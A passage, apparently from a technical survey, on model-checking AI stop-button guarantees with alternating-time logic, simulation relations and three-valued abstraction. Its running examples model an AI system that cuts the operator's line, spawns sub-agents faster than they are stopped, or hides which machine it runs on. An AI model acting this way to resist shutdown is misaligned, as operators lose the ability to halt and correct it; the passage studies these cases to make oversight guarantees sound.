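*CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) uses a *combined simulation*, which also imposes two requirements on a single relation. The first matches player 1's moves, as our condition 2 does for the operator. The other requires every step of the first model to have a counterpart in the second model, which is the reverse of our condition 3. Combined simulation therefore preserves formulas that mix ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ ("player 1 can force") with ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ ("on some run"), but the halt claim needs "on all runs".

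The two-state model and design A pass the 2014 test because the only abstract step out of run leads to halted, and design A has that step too. An engineer who used this relation for the halt claim would therefore accept the abstraction that gave the wrong answer.

The paper's own example also shows that separate relations are not enough. Its two games pass the tests for simulation and for alternating simulation, but the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(p ∧ ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X q) is true in the first and false in the second. The formula means that player 1 can force a next state that has the label p and from which some step leads to q. The largest alternating simulation contains a pair of states that no simulation contains, and it depends on that pair.

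The paper also gives an algorithm that extends the game between the challenger and the matcher by letting the challenger choose, at every pair of states, which of the two requirements to test next. Solving the game still takes quadratic time. To adapt the algorithm to the halt claim, we swap the roles of the two models in the part that tests single steps.

### Claims that somebody cannot do something

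A safety case often includes claims of inability, such as "no outsider can halt the machine". If we add a third player, *out*, to represent outsiders, we can write this claim about the present state as ¬⟨⟨out⟩⟩F halted. The formula negates an ability claim, so the preservation theorem does not apply in its usual direction.

Suppose the outsider's only move in the abstract version of design C is to do nothing, but in the concrete system the outsider can also forge a stop signal that halts the machine. The combined relation for the halt claim still holds if we relate each state to the one with the same name. This is because the operator's moves have the same possible results as before, and the abstract game already has a step from run to halted, which occurs when the system cuts the line. So the halt claim carries over. But the claim that the outsider cannot force a halt, ¬⟨⟨out⟩⟩F halted,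 is true in the abstract model and false in the concrete one.

An outsider's inability carries over from the abstract model to the concrete one if there is an alternating simulation for the outsider from the concrete model to the abstract one. By the preservation theorem, anything the outsider can force in the concrete model they can also force in the abstract model. So if they cannot force a halt in the abstract model, they cannot force one in the concrete model either. In the example, no such simulation exists, because forging a signal guarantees a halt and doing nothing does not.

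To support both kinds of claim, an abstract model must give the operator no more power than they really have and the outsider no less. For the permanent version, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨out⟩⟩F halted, the same relation must also match every concrete step with an abstract one, as in condition 3.

One can instead prove the stronger claim that the operator and the system together can keep the machine running whatever the outsider does, which implies that the outsider cannot force a halt. This claim, written ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩G ¬halted, has no "not" before a coalition, so it carries over in the usual direction, with the outsider now among the opponents. In turn-based games the two claims are equivalent. With simultaneous moves, the stronger claim may be false even though the outsider cannot force a halt, just as a rock-paper-scissors player cannot be sure of avoiding a loss even though the opponent cannot force a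 win.

The rule that two operators must act together is ¬⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted ∧ ¬⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F halted ∧ ⟨⟨op1, op2⟩⟩F halted. To carry it over at the initial state, we need an alternating simulation from concrete to abstract for each operator alone and one from abstract to concrete for the pair. If the rule has to hold at every moment, all three simulations must be the same relation, read in the appropriate direction, and that relation must also meet condition 3.

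### Alternating bisimulation

A relation is an *alternating bisimulation* for *A* if it is an alternating simulation for *A* in both directions. Related states then satisfy the same ATL\* formulas built with ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, even when negation appears anywhere in the formula. The proof needs only one more case, for negation. If ¬φ were true at *w* and false at *w′*, then φ would be true at *w′* and, by the reverse direction, also at *w*, contradicting the truth of ¬φ there.

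If one relation passes this test for every coalition, it preserves all of ATL\*. With 20 players there are more than a million coalitions, but to carry over a particular formula we only need to test the coalitions it mentions.

Conversely, finite models that satisfy the same ATL\* formulas are related by an alternating bisimulation. Logicians call such a two-way match between a relation and a logic the *Hennessy-Milner property*. The 1998 paper proved this property for players who see the whole state, as Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues note in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020). The property can fail when players have limited information, and the relation in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) is sufficient but not necessary for preserving ATL\*.

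Two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar, because each direction may use a different relation. Mutual simulation is enough for the controller design of Gleizer and colleagues because "some controller achieves the goal" is a positive claim. It would not be enough for a formula such as ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X¬⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, because the inner negation requires simulation in the reverse direction at the same pair of states reached by the outer operator.

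With alternating bisimulation, the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which claims to carry over. Cerrito and David use it to minimize models of ATL\* formulas, transforming a model step by step until no smaller bisimilar one exists. They plan to add the method to TATL, a program that decides whether a formula has a model.

The disadvantage of alternating bisimulation is that it permits much less simplification, because it may merge two states only if no ATL\* formula distinguishes them. In the example with idle and busy, the abstract state run satisfies ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩X halted, because the system can always cut the line there, but an idle machine does not satisfy it. So the two models are not bisimilar, although the halt claim carries over. The abstract model gives the system more power than it really has, which makes the halt claim harder to prove but no less reliable.

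### Strategy Logic and equilibria

Alternating bisimulation does not preserve the truth of Strategy Logic formulas, which refer to strategies by name. The two small machines that distinguished Strategy Logic from ATL\* are a counterexample. In the second machine, the system has an extra option, *listen*, which halts the machine only if the operator presses.

Relating each state to the one with the same name gives an alternating bisimulation for every coalition. When the coalition is the system alone, *continue* on the first machine matches *listen* on the second, because *continue* keeps the machine running, which is one of the two possible results of *listen*. The other is halting. For the operator alone, every move on either machine can lead to either result. For the operator and the system together, both machines have the same steps. An engineer who simplified the second machine into the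 first would preserve the truth value of every ATL\* formula but lose the policy of always listening, which made the button useful.

Belardinelli, Dima and Murano (2018), in *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies*, cite an earlier result that even standard bisimulation does not preserve all of Strategy Logic. Local isomorphism does, but it is a much stronger requirement and so leaves little room to simplify a model. They therefore looked for relations that preserve parts of the logic.

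One-Goal Strategy Logic has a bisimulation with the Hennessy-Milner property. The formula ∃x ∀z (op1, x)(op2, x)(sys, z) F halted, in which two operators follow the same strategy, is in this fragment. Alternating bisimulation does not preserve this formula because it does not depend on the names of moves. If we rename the second operator's *press* to *push*, no ability changes, but the two operators can no longer share a strategy in which both press.

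Belardinelli and colleagues also treat a fragment called *Strict Strategy Logic*, where a formula must assign each strategy to a player as soon as it introduces that strategy. The bisimulation for this fragment preserves all its formulas but lacks the Hennessy-Milner property, so two models may agree on every formula in the fragment without being bisimilar. If no two players may share a strategy, the fragment is exactly as expressive as ATL\* with strategy contexts. The policy formula belongs to the fragment, since we can assign the policy to the system immediately. They also show that removing dominated strategies, a standard simplification in game theory, produces a game bisimilar to the original.

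The existence of a Nash equilibrium can also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a game with three players. Player 1 wants p to become true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants neither ever to become true. The game has a Nash equilibrium. Play continues in exactly the same way from two of its states, so many verification tools would automatically merge them to save memory, but the merged game has no Nash equilibrium.

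The merger matters because strategies usually depend on the sequence of states so far. Two states with identical futures can reflect different pasts, so a player can respond to them differently. Bisimilarity in this paper is stricter than alternating bisimulation because it matches joint moves by name. Bisimilar games therefore have the same sequences of joint moves and labels, but their sequences of states can differ. If strategies depend on the joint moves so far, the existence of equilibria and the truth of Strategy Logic formulas carry over.

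With the usual strategies, Gutierrez and colleagues obtain a positive result only for certain two-player games and some other special classes. Their negative result also holds for alternating bisimulation. These results do not affect the halt claim, which does not depend on what the players want. They would affect a safety argument that an operator, an AI system and a third party, each pursuing its own goals, will settle into behaviour that leaves the button working, because merging even identical parts of the model could invalidate that argument.

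### Comparing whole strategies

Alternating simulation compares two models one step at a time. The 1998 paper also defined a coarser relation, *alternating trace containment*, which compares whole strategies. The trace of a run is its sequence of labels. For a coalition *A*, the relation requires that

∀*F* ∃*F′* ∀*G′* ∃*G*: the runs that (*F*, *G*) and (*F′*, *G′*) produce have the same trace.

Here *F* and *F′* are joint strategies for *A* in the first and second models, and *G* and *G′* are strategies for the others. The quantifiers come in the same order as in alternating simulation, but each player chooses once for the entire game. For every *F*, the coalition needs an *F′* that allows only traces *F* allows.

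Alternating trace containment therefore preserves claims of the form ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ψ, where ψ is an LTL formula containing no ability claims. If every trace that *F* allows satisfies ψ, so does every trace that *F′* allows. The copied strategy in the proof of the preservation theorem is such an *F′*, so alternating simulation implies alternating trace containment.

The converse fails when the timing of a decision matters. Suppose that on one console the operator pauses the machine and then chooses whether to halt it or let it resume. On a second console, the operator has to make that choice before the pause. Nobody else influences the outcome. Both consoles allow the same traces, and the operator can bring about any of them on either, so trace containment holds in both directions. But the formula

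⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X ¬halted)

is true only on the first. It means that the operator can reach a state in which both options are still open, and on the second console the paused machine has only one possible next state. Trace containment loses this kind of claim, and with it the nested claims that a stop button usually needs.

According to *Alternating refinement relations*, deciding alternating trace containment is also much harder: it is EXPTIME-complete, while alternating simulation takes polynomial time. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the claim has a single ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, the models are small, and alternating simulation fails because of timing. It has no benefit for deterministic interface automata, because the two relations coincide there, as Janssen and colleagues recall.

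In the weaker relation that Janssen and colleagues recommend for comparing components, the challenger picks both of its strategies before the matcher picks either, so the quantifier order becomes ∀∀∃∃. For a stop button, this relation would not preserve the guarantee we want, because the operator's strategy *F′* could depend on *G′*, the policy the system is going to follow. It would preserve only the weaker claim that every policy has some response that halts the machine.

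### Choosing the relation

In the table, "forward" means from the abstract model to the concrete one, and "backward" means the reverse. If a claim nests different coalitions, a single relation must meet all the listed conditions.

| Claim proved on the abstract model | Example | Relation needed |
|---|---|---|
| *A* can force a goal, with no ability claims inside it | ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | forward alternating trace containment for *A*; forward alternating simulation is also enough and is easier to check |
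| Nested abilities of one coalition | ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | forward alternating simulation for that coalition |
| On all runs | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(pressed → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted) | every concrete step has an abstract counterpart |
| On some run | ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩G ¬halted, with no other players | every abstract step has a concrete counterpart |
| The halt claim | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | forward alternating simulation for the operator, and every concrete step has an abstract counterpart |
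| Inability now | ¬⟨⟨out⟩⟩F halted | backward alternating simulation for the outsider |
| Permanent inability | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨out⟩⟩F halted | backward alternating simulation for the outsider, and every concrete step has an abstract counterpart |
| Any ATL\* formula | ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X¬⟨⟨sys⟩⟩F halted | alternating bisimulation for every coalition in the formula |
| One-Goal Strategy Logic | ∃x ∀z (op1, x)(op2, x)(sys, z) F halted | the 2018 bisimulation for this fragment |
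| Full Strategy Logic | Nash equilibria among several players | local isomorphism |

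## Building a simplified model that does not overstate the operator's power

An engineer can build the abstract model following rules that guarantee a combined relation, rather than search for one. A proof on the abstract model then carries over to the original model without a separate test.

### Four steps

1. Decide which concrete states to merge into one abstract state. Merged states must have the same labels, so a halted state never merges with a running one.
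2. Give the operator a move in an abstract state only if the operator has that move in every concrete state merged there.
3. Give the system every move that it has in at least one of those concrete states.
4. Where the result of a move depends on which concrete state the game is in, let the system choose that state.

For step 1, engineers often use *predicate abstraction*. They pick a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the line is up" or "the queue is empty", and merge all the concrete states in which the same conditions hold.

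Steps 3 and 4 together make each system move in an abstract state *u* a pair (*w*, *b*), where *w* is one of the merged concrete states and *b* is a system move at *w*. If α(*w*) is the abstract state that represents *w*, the operator's move *a* and the pair (*w*, *b*) lead from *u* to

α(δ(*w*, *a*, *b*)).

This lets the abstract system choose afresh at every step which concrete state the game is in, even if that contradicts its last choice. No real system can do this. The extra power can make a halt harder to force, but never easier.

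The proof carries over because the relation that pairs each concrete state *w* with α(*w*) is an alternating simulation for the operator. The labels of the two states agree by step 1. The operator can match each abstract move *a* by playing *a* itself at *w*, because if the system replies with *b*, the abstract system could have chosen (*w*, *b*).

The halt claim also requires every concrete step to have an abstract counterpart. Step 2 can break this condition by deleting operator moves that only some of the merged states have. The halt claim may then pass when it should fail, as it did when the abstract model left out *wait*. One remedy is to merge only states where the operator has the same moves. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, apply this restriction to all the players and also merge moves so that more states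 qualify. The other remedy is to keep those moves when evaluating ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ but exclude them when evaluating ⟨⟨op⟩⟩, which requires two kinds of transition.

### Why adding behaviour for everyone is unsafe

The usual abstraction for closed systems has a step between two abstract states whenever at least one concrete state in the first has a step to a concrete state in the second. This can add behaviour but never removes any, so it is safe for claims about all runs. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that if every execution of the abstraction has a linear-time property, so does every execution of the system. The abstraction is unsafe for claims that some run exists. For example, the paper gives a formula for the claim that three steps can lead to *x* = 0. An abstraction may contain such a path when the system does not, because one step may end in a different concrete state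 from the one where the next begins.

An ability claim is both existential and universal, because some operator move must work against every reply. Adding extra replies to the simplified model cannot produce a false certificate, but adding extra operator moves can.

Suppose we merge design A's states run and cut into one abstract state, *on*. A press halts the machine from run but not from cut. If we let the operator choose any result that is possible from either state, the operator can go from *on* to halted, so the halt claim is true in the abstract model although it is false in design A. Under the four steps, the system can answer every press by choosing cut, so the game stays in *on* and we can't prove the halt claim. This avoids certifying a false claim, but it also prevents us from proving that ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted holds at run, which is true.

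In *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, Namjoshi applies the same asymmetry to branching-time claims. He combines the program with an automaton for the property. In the combined system, an OR state needs one good successor and an AND state needs all its successors to be good. His abstraction may add transitions at AND states and remove them at OR states.

### Counting sub-agents

Suppose an AI system runs *c* sub-agents, where *c* is between 0 and 10, and counts as halted when *c* = 0. At each step the operator stops two sub-agents and the system starts *s* new ones, so *c* becomes max(*c* − 2 + *s*, 0).

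We compare two systems in which the operator stops two sub-agents per step. The *slow* system starts at most one per step, so *c* falls by at least one each time and the operator gets it from 10 to 0 within 10 steps. The *fast* system may start two per step, so it can keep *c* at 10 forever.

Now we merge the counts from 1 to 10 into one abstract state, *active*. In either system, one step can lead from active to halted (for example, from 1 to 0) or back to active (for example, from 10 to 9). The two abstract models therefore have the same steps, and a method that uses only those steps must give the same answer for both.

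| | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted at *c* = 10 | true | false |
| Merged model, operator settles the uncertainty | certified | certified, wrongly |
| Merged model, system settles the uncertainty | not proved | not proved |

Letting the system settle the uncertainty avoids the false certificate, but it also loses the proof for the slow system.

### Why "eventually" claims are lost

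The longest run of the slow system passes through the counts 10, 9, 8 and so on, once each. Merging the counts turns this finite path into a loop at active, and the abstract system can stay in the loop forever by choosing *c* = 10 at every step. An "always" claim is more likely to hold despite such loops, because repeating a loop violates the claim only if some step leads to a bad state.

This limits how small the abstract model can be. Because each round of the checker's loop for F adds at least one state, a model with *n* states can prove ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted only if the operator can force a halt within *n* − 1 steps. The slow system can delay the halt for 10 steps, so the abstract model needs at least 11 states, one for each count. A finer split restores the proof only when every count has its own state.

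Such a split may still be worthwhile if the concrete states also record each sub-agent's memory and current task, because the concrete model would then have far more states than the 11 abstract ones.

A *decreasing measure* restores the proof without the split. It assigns a natural number to each concrete state so that some operator strategy lowers the number at every step until the machine halts. Since a natural number cannot fall forever, the machine must halt. For the slow system the measure is *c* itself, because *c* − 2 + *s* is at most *c* − 1. This argument works for every starting count, even if *c* has no upper limit. It correctly fails for the fast system, where *s* = 2 leaves *c* unchanged.

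The engineer can add the result to the two-state model as a fairness constraint that the game does not stay in active forever, and then use the model to prove the halt. The constraint resembles the fairness assumptions about schedulers, but the engineer has proved it instead of assuming it.

De Alfaro and colleagues confirm that "always" claims are easier to preserve by proving that any safety formula true in a game, even one with infinitely many states, can be proved on some finite abstraction of that game. They cite Dams and Namjoshi as showing that, for closed systems, adding fairness constraints extends this result to every μ-calculus formula. But the theorem shows only that a finite abstraction exists. Its proof merges states that satisfy the same parts of the formula, so building the abstraction this way requires already knowing which states those are, and that knowledge would make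 the abstraction mostly unnecessary.

### True, false and unknown

When the claim fails in a model that favours the system, the engineer cannot tell whether the design is bad or the model is too coarse. *Three-valued abstraction* separates these cases by allowing the answers true, false and unknown. An answer of true or false also holds for the concrete model, while unknown means the engineer needs a finer model.

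The method uses *may transitions* to overestimate what can happen and *must transitions* to underestimate it. A may transition leads from abstract state *u* to abstract state *v* if some concrete state in *u* has a step to some concrete state in *v*. A must transition leads from *u* to *v* if every concrete state in *u* has such a step.

Must transitions to single abstract states can miss something a player can certainly do. Suppose a press always halts the machine, but the halt is logged when the press happens in some of the merged states and unlogged when it happens in others. Since "logged" is a label, the two outcomes belong to different abstract states. Neither is reachable from every merged state, so the operator has no must transition to a halt.

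De Alfaro and colleagues therefore let a must transition lead to a *set* of abstract states. Such a transition from *u* requires every concrete state in *u* to have a step to some state in the set. The player chooses the set but not which member comes next. In the example, the operator has a must transition to the set {halted and logged, halted and unlogged}, which is enough to prove the halt.

They illustrate the same point with the program statement *x* = *z*, which gives *x* the value of *z*. Their abstract model records only whether *x* is odd, whether *y* is positive and whether *z* is negative. After the statement, *x* may be odd or even, so no single abstract state is guaranteed. A *must* transition to the set of both possible states still records that the statement does not change *y* or *z*.

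With set-valued must transitions, the abstraction is as precise as the choice of merged states allows. An engineer can also merge states in stages, because merging twice gives the same model as merging all at once. If each must transition can have only a single target, merging in stages can lose information.

In a turn-based game, the rules for ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ are as follows.

| Whose turn it is | ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ is certainly true if | ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ is possibly true if |
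|---|---|---|
| A member of *A* | some must transition leads to a set in which φ is certainly true everywhere | some may transition leads to a state where φ is possibly true |
| An opponent | φ is certainly true after every may transition | every must transition leads to a set that contains a state where φ is possibly true |

The answer is "true" if the formula is certainly true, "false" if it isn't even possibly true, and "unknown" otherwise.

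With these rules, the two-state model can distinguish the slow system from the fast one without any split. The operator in this example has only one move, so the system decides every step and the game counts as turn-based. In both systems, the may transitions from active lead to active and halted, but the must transitions differ. The fast system can start two sub-agents at any count, so it has a must transition from active to {active}. By repeating it, the system can prevent a halt forever, so the answer is false. The slow system has no such transition, because from a count of 1 it cannot avoid 0. Its must transition leads only to {active, halted}, so the answer is unknown and the model needs more detail to settle the claim.

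### Preserving every formula

De Alfaro and colleagues state their main theorem for the *alternating μ-calculus*. This logic combines ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X with two operators, μ and ν, which pick out the smallest and the largest solution of an equation. A model checker's loops for F and G compute such solutions, and all of ATL\* translates into the logic. The halt claim becomes

ν*Y*. ((μ*Z*. (halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X *Z*)) ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X *Y*).

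The μ part describes the states where the operator can force a halt, and the ν part requires that no play leaves them.

One model *refines* another if a relation between their states meets four conditions for every related pair:

- Any label that has a definite value in the coarser state has the same value in the finer one.
- The same player moves in both states.
- Every may transition of the finer state has a counterpart in the coarser one.
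- For every must transition of the coarser state to a set *V*, the finer state has one to a set *V′* in which each member is related to some member of *V*.

By the theorem, if one state refines another, every formula of the alternating μ-calculus that is true in the coarser state is true in the finer one, and every false formula stays false. A formula whose value is unknown in the coarser state may become true or false in the finer one. The converse also holds if every state has finitely many transitions, so a state that keeps all of another state's true and false values refines it.

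Merging states as described above always gives a model that the concrete one refines, so the engineer does not need a separate relation for each coalition. A single abstract model is enough to check the halt claim, the claim that an outsider cannot force a halt, and any other claim that nests abilities. Every definite answer it gives also holds in the concrete model.

Ordinary turn-based games are *determined*, which means that if one side cannot force an LTL goal, the other can prevent it. Three-valued games have a weaker version of this property. Either the coalition can certainly force the goal, or its opponents can certainly prevent it, or the model leaves both possibilities open. In the last case, the coalition may be able to force the goal in one refinement of the model, while its opponents can prevent it in another.

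The extra answer adds little computation. De Alfaro and colleagues translate a three-valued game into an ordinary one in linear time, so checking it is no harder in principle. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, treat may and must transitions as a special case of logics with many truth values. They also translate the problem so that an existing checker can solve it, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of truth values. They prove that no translation of the formula alone works for their whole logic, so their translation has to take the model into account.

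The theorem covers any number of players who take turns, but de Alfaro and colleagues say that their ideas are "not directly applicable to concurrent games", where players move simultaneously. This limit matters for a stop button because a press and a cut may happen at the same time.

For the halt claim, we can avoid this problem by first converting the game into a turn-based one, as the fast ATL algorithm does, so that the operator commits to a move and the system then responds. The conversion does not change whether claims about ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ hold, but it overstates what the system can force, because the system now sees the operator's move first. A safety case that also contains claims about ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ therefore needs a method that handles simultaneous moves.

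### Many agents moving at once

Ball and Kupferman (2006), in *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems*, provide a method for building a simplified model that does not overstate an agent's power, for use with the alternating μ-calculus. Each agent has one set of transitions that overestimates its power and another that underestimates it. The relation between a coarser and a finer model depends on a chosen set of agents, as in alternating simulation.

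For predicate abstraction, they show how a theorem prover can automate the reasoning. The prover has to decide questions such as "does a press halt the machine from every state where the line is up and the queue is empty?" If the prover cannot decide a question, it is safe to leave out the must transition and keep the may transition. This may produce more "unknown" answers but no wrong ones.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2017), in *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, abstract each agent separately. To prove a claim, they are pessimistic about what the coalition can do, allowing it only its must transitions, and optimistic about what everyone else can do. Their preservation theorem covers formulas that mention a single coalition, so it doesn't directly apply to the halt claim, which mentions two.

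When players move simultaneously, some rules for "false" can leave a claim unknown even if no states have been merged. In Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's logic, a claim that a coalition can achieve a goal is false only if the other agents can prevent the goal. If two agents simultaneously choose heads or tails, one cannot force a match and the other cannot prevent one, so the claim that the first can force a match is unknown, and splitting states would not help. In Belardinelli and Lomuscio's logic, a claim is false if every strategy of the coalition fails even when we overestimate the coalition's power. On a model with no merged states, this rule always gives the same answer as ordinary ATL.

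*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to formulas that name strategies. "There is a strategy *x*" is true if a strategy made of must moves succeeds, and false if every strategy made of may moves fails. "For every strategy *x*" reverses the roles, and is true only if every strategy made of may moves succeeds. This extension could carry claims about a deployed policy from the simplified model to the full one, although alternating bisimulation doesn't preserve such claims.

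### When the answer is unknown

The engineer must now decide which abstract state to split. For claims about all runs, the standard method is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes how it can start with no predicates. If the abstract model contains a path to an error, the checker tests whether the program can follow that path. If it can't, a new predicate splits a state, which removes the path. Paths of other lengths may remain, and each may need another split.

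No single path can show that an ability claim fails, so refinement has to be based on what each side can certainly or possibly force. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes a tool that sorts states into winning, losing and unknown, then refines at the boundary, a technique from de Alfaro and Roy. The tool searches the unknown abstract states for concrete states from which the player can move straight into the certainly winning set, and splits these off so that the winning set grows.

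On the slow system, the winning set at first contains only 0. Every choice the system has at *c* = 1 leads to 0, so we split off 1. Every choice at 2 then leads to 0 or 1, so we split off 2, and so on. After nine splits only 10 is left in active, and it too leads only to winning states, so the answer changes from unknown to true.

*AbsSynthe* (2014) applies a similar two-sided estimate to circuits that must avoid errors. It computes the states from which the environment can certainly force an error and those from which it possibly can. No controller exists if the initial state is in the first set, and one does exist if the initial state is outside the second. Otherwise the algorithm adds a predicate, makes another of the circuit's memory elements visible and tries again. *When not losing is better than winning* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues, 2007) covers the full μ-calculus for systems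 without players. It guides the refinement with *non-losing strategies*, which avoid defeat without necessarily winning.

*Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, gives an algorithm for ATL that looks for a *failure pair*. This is an abstract state and a formula whose value there is unknown even though all the smaller formulas it depends on have definite values, so the merging at that state must be the cause. If the original formula uses F, G or U, the algorithm traces the problem to a single step, so the failure pair contains a formula with X.

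The example is an auction in which each bid is one higher than the last and every bidder has a spending limit. The question is whether the auction must end. At first, the model for a bidder with a limit of 10 records only whether the latest bid is 0 and whether it is below 10. Bids from 1 to 9 therefore share one abstract state. The auction seems able to stay in that state forever, so the answer is unknown.

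The algorithm then tests an abstract step from "between 1 and 9" to "at least 10" on the concrete bids 1 and 10. A bid of 1 can lead only to 2, so the formula "the old bid is 1 and the new bid is one higher" contradicts "the new bid is 10". A theorem prover can extract an *interpolant* from such a contradiction, which is a statement that follows from the first formula, contradicts the second and uses only symbols that occur in both. Here the interpolant is "the new bid is at most 2". The algorithm adds this condition to its predicates and rebuilds the model.

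The answer is still unknown after this split. It becomes true only when every possible bid up to the limit has its own state, as with the counts of sub-agents. But the initial model was enough to prove that the bidders can together arrange to buy the item for 1 in two rounds, because that claim has a fixed number of steps.

Refinement may never end if the concrete model is infinite. If *c* had no upper limit, we could split off the counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, even though the operator can defeat the slow system from every count. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) criticizes several refinement methods, including Ball and Kupferman's, because they may not terminate if a winning strategy has to repeat a loop an unbounded number of times.

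### Results and current tools

In published examples, merging states can make a model much smaller, but an "eventually" claim can quickly undo the reduction. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn model a sender that transmits 32 bits to a receiver over a channel that may drop messages. The concrete model has about 10¹⁹ reachable states. Belardinelli and Lomuscio model a controller that admits two trains to a tunnel and counts how often each has used it. The counts have no limit, so the concrete model is infinite. The controller's actions depend only on which count is larger, so the abstract model records just that.

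| Example | Concrete states | Abstract states | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and channel can get a given bit to the receiver | about 10¹⁹ | 4 | true |
| Channel can block the acknowledgement forever | about 10¹⁹ | 2 | true |
| Sender and channel can complete the whole transmission | about 10¹⁹ | 2 | unknown |
| The same, after refinement | about 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁹ | true |
| Bidders can buy the item for 1 in two rounds | infinite | finite | true |
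| The auction must end | infinite | finite, with every bid up to the limit separate | true |
| Train controller | infinite | 162 | none reported for the abstract model |

For the whole transmission, the refined abstract model has only 2³² − 1 fewer states than the concrete one, a reduction of about one state in four billion. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn report that no smaller abstraction can settle the claim. They say symbolic checkers can comfortably handle 10¹⁵ states and beyond, but they consider the concrete model out of reach, and the refined one is hardly smaller.

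The researchers worked all these examples by hand, so the table doesn't measure running times. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn use a weak reading of ATL, under which ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F φ means only that the coalition "may be able to ensure" φ. A certificate for a stop button would need the ordinary reading.

Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues added three-valued abstraction for Strategy Logic to the model checker MCMAS and tested it on a scheduling problem. The abstraction shrank the models enough for the tool to check instances that were too large for existing checkers.

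The engineer may be unable to list the concrete states. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the may/must methods for strategic claims that they surveyed all start from such a list. Their own method instead removes variables from the short description of each agent, which directly gives a short description of the abstract model. They tested it on a simplified model of the Estonian voting system. But the method only adds behaviour, so it is sound for claims about all runs but not for ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ claims. An engineer could use it for the button claim, "on every run, a press leads to a halt", but not for the halt claim.

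The most active recent work concerns games with infinitely many states, where a program must both check that a winning strategy exists and find one. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes tools that turn such a game into a finite LTL problem, pass it to an existing solver and refine the abstraction if the result isn't realistic. One of them adds *liveness refinement* to handle unbounded loops, the kind of help the slow system needs.

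*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) uses the finite abstraction differently. It solves the abstract game first and uses the winning strategies as hints for dividing the infinite game into smaller problems. It then solves these by *acceleration*. The program proves that repeating a move brings the game ever closer to its target, then adds all the states covered by that argument to the winning set at once instead of round by round. For the slow system, one such argument would cover every count. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) continues this work and cites Heim and Dimitrova's Issy, a tool for specifying and synthesizing infinite-state systems.

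*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* avoids abstraction. It writes the strategy as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and searches for values that make the strategy win. The paper describes this as the first method that handles non-linear games and also guarantees completeness. However, a single polynomial has to describe the whole strategy, so the method, unlike two older ones, cannot produce strategies that use different formulas in different regions. An operator's procedure often has this piecewise form, for example "stop two sub-agents at a time while more than five are running, and then cut the power".

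## When the operator cannot see the whole state

An operator may have a winning move in every state and still be unable to force a halt, because they cannot tell which state the game is in. Plain ATL lets a strategy depend on the exact state, so a claim proved in it may rely on choices that no real operator could make.

### Two machines and one switch

Suppose the system runs on machine 1 or machine 2. The operator cannot tell which, and can cut the power to one of the machines, once. The game has five states:

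- **start:** the system picks a machine while the operator waits.
- **on1** and **on2:** the system is running on machine 1 or machine 2. The operator can wait, cut 1 or cut 2.
- **spent:** the operator has cut the wrong machine, and the system runs for ever.
- **halted:** the system has stopped for good.

In on1, cut 1 leads to halted and cut 2 leads to spent. In on2 it is the other way round. Waiting changes nothing.

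In plain ATL, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at start, because the strategy "cut 1 in on1, cut 2 in on2" always works. But the operator cannot follow this strategy, because on1 and on2 look the same to them.

To express this, we add to the model a relation ∼ᵢ for each player *i*, where *s* ∼ᵢ *s′* means that *i* cannot distinguish the states *s* and *s′*. The player must have the same moves in both states, or the list of moves would reveal the difference. A *uniform strategy* makes the same choice in situations the player cannot tell apart. If the operator is limited to uniform strategies, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false at start, because each such strategy either never cuts the power or fixes in advance which machine to cut, and the system may be running on the other one.

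*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) describes the plain ATL claim as what a coalition might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". A designer can remove the need to guess by adding a lamp that shows which machine is running, or a switch that stops both. The switch is safer if the system might be able to control the lamp.

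### Memory

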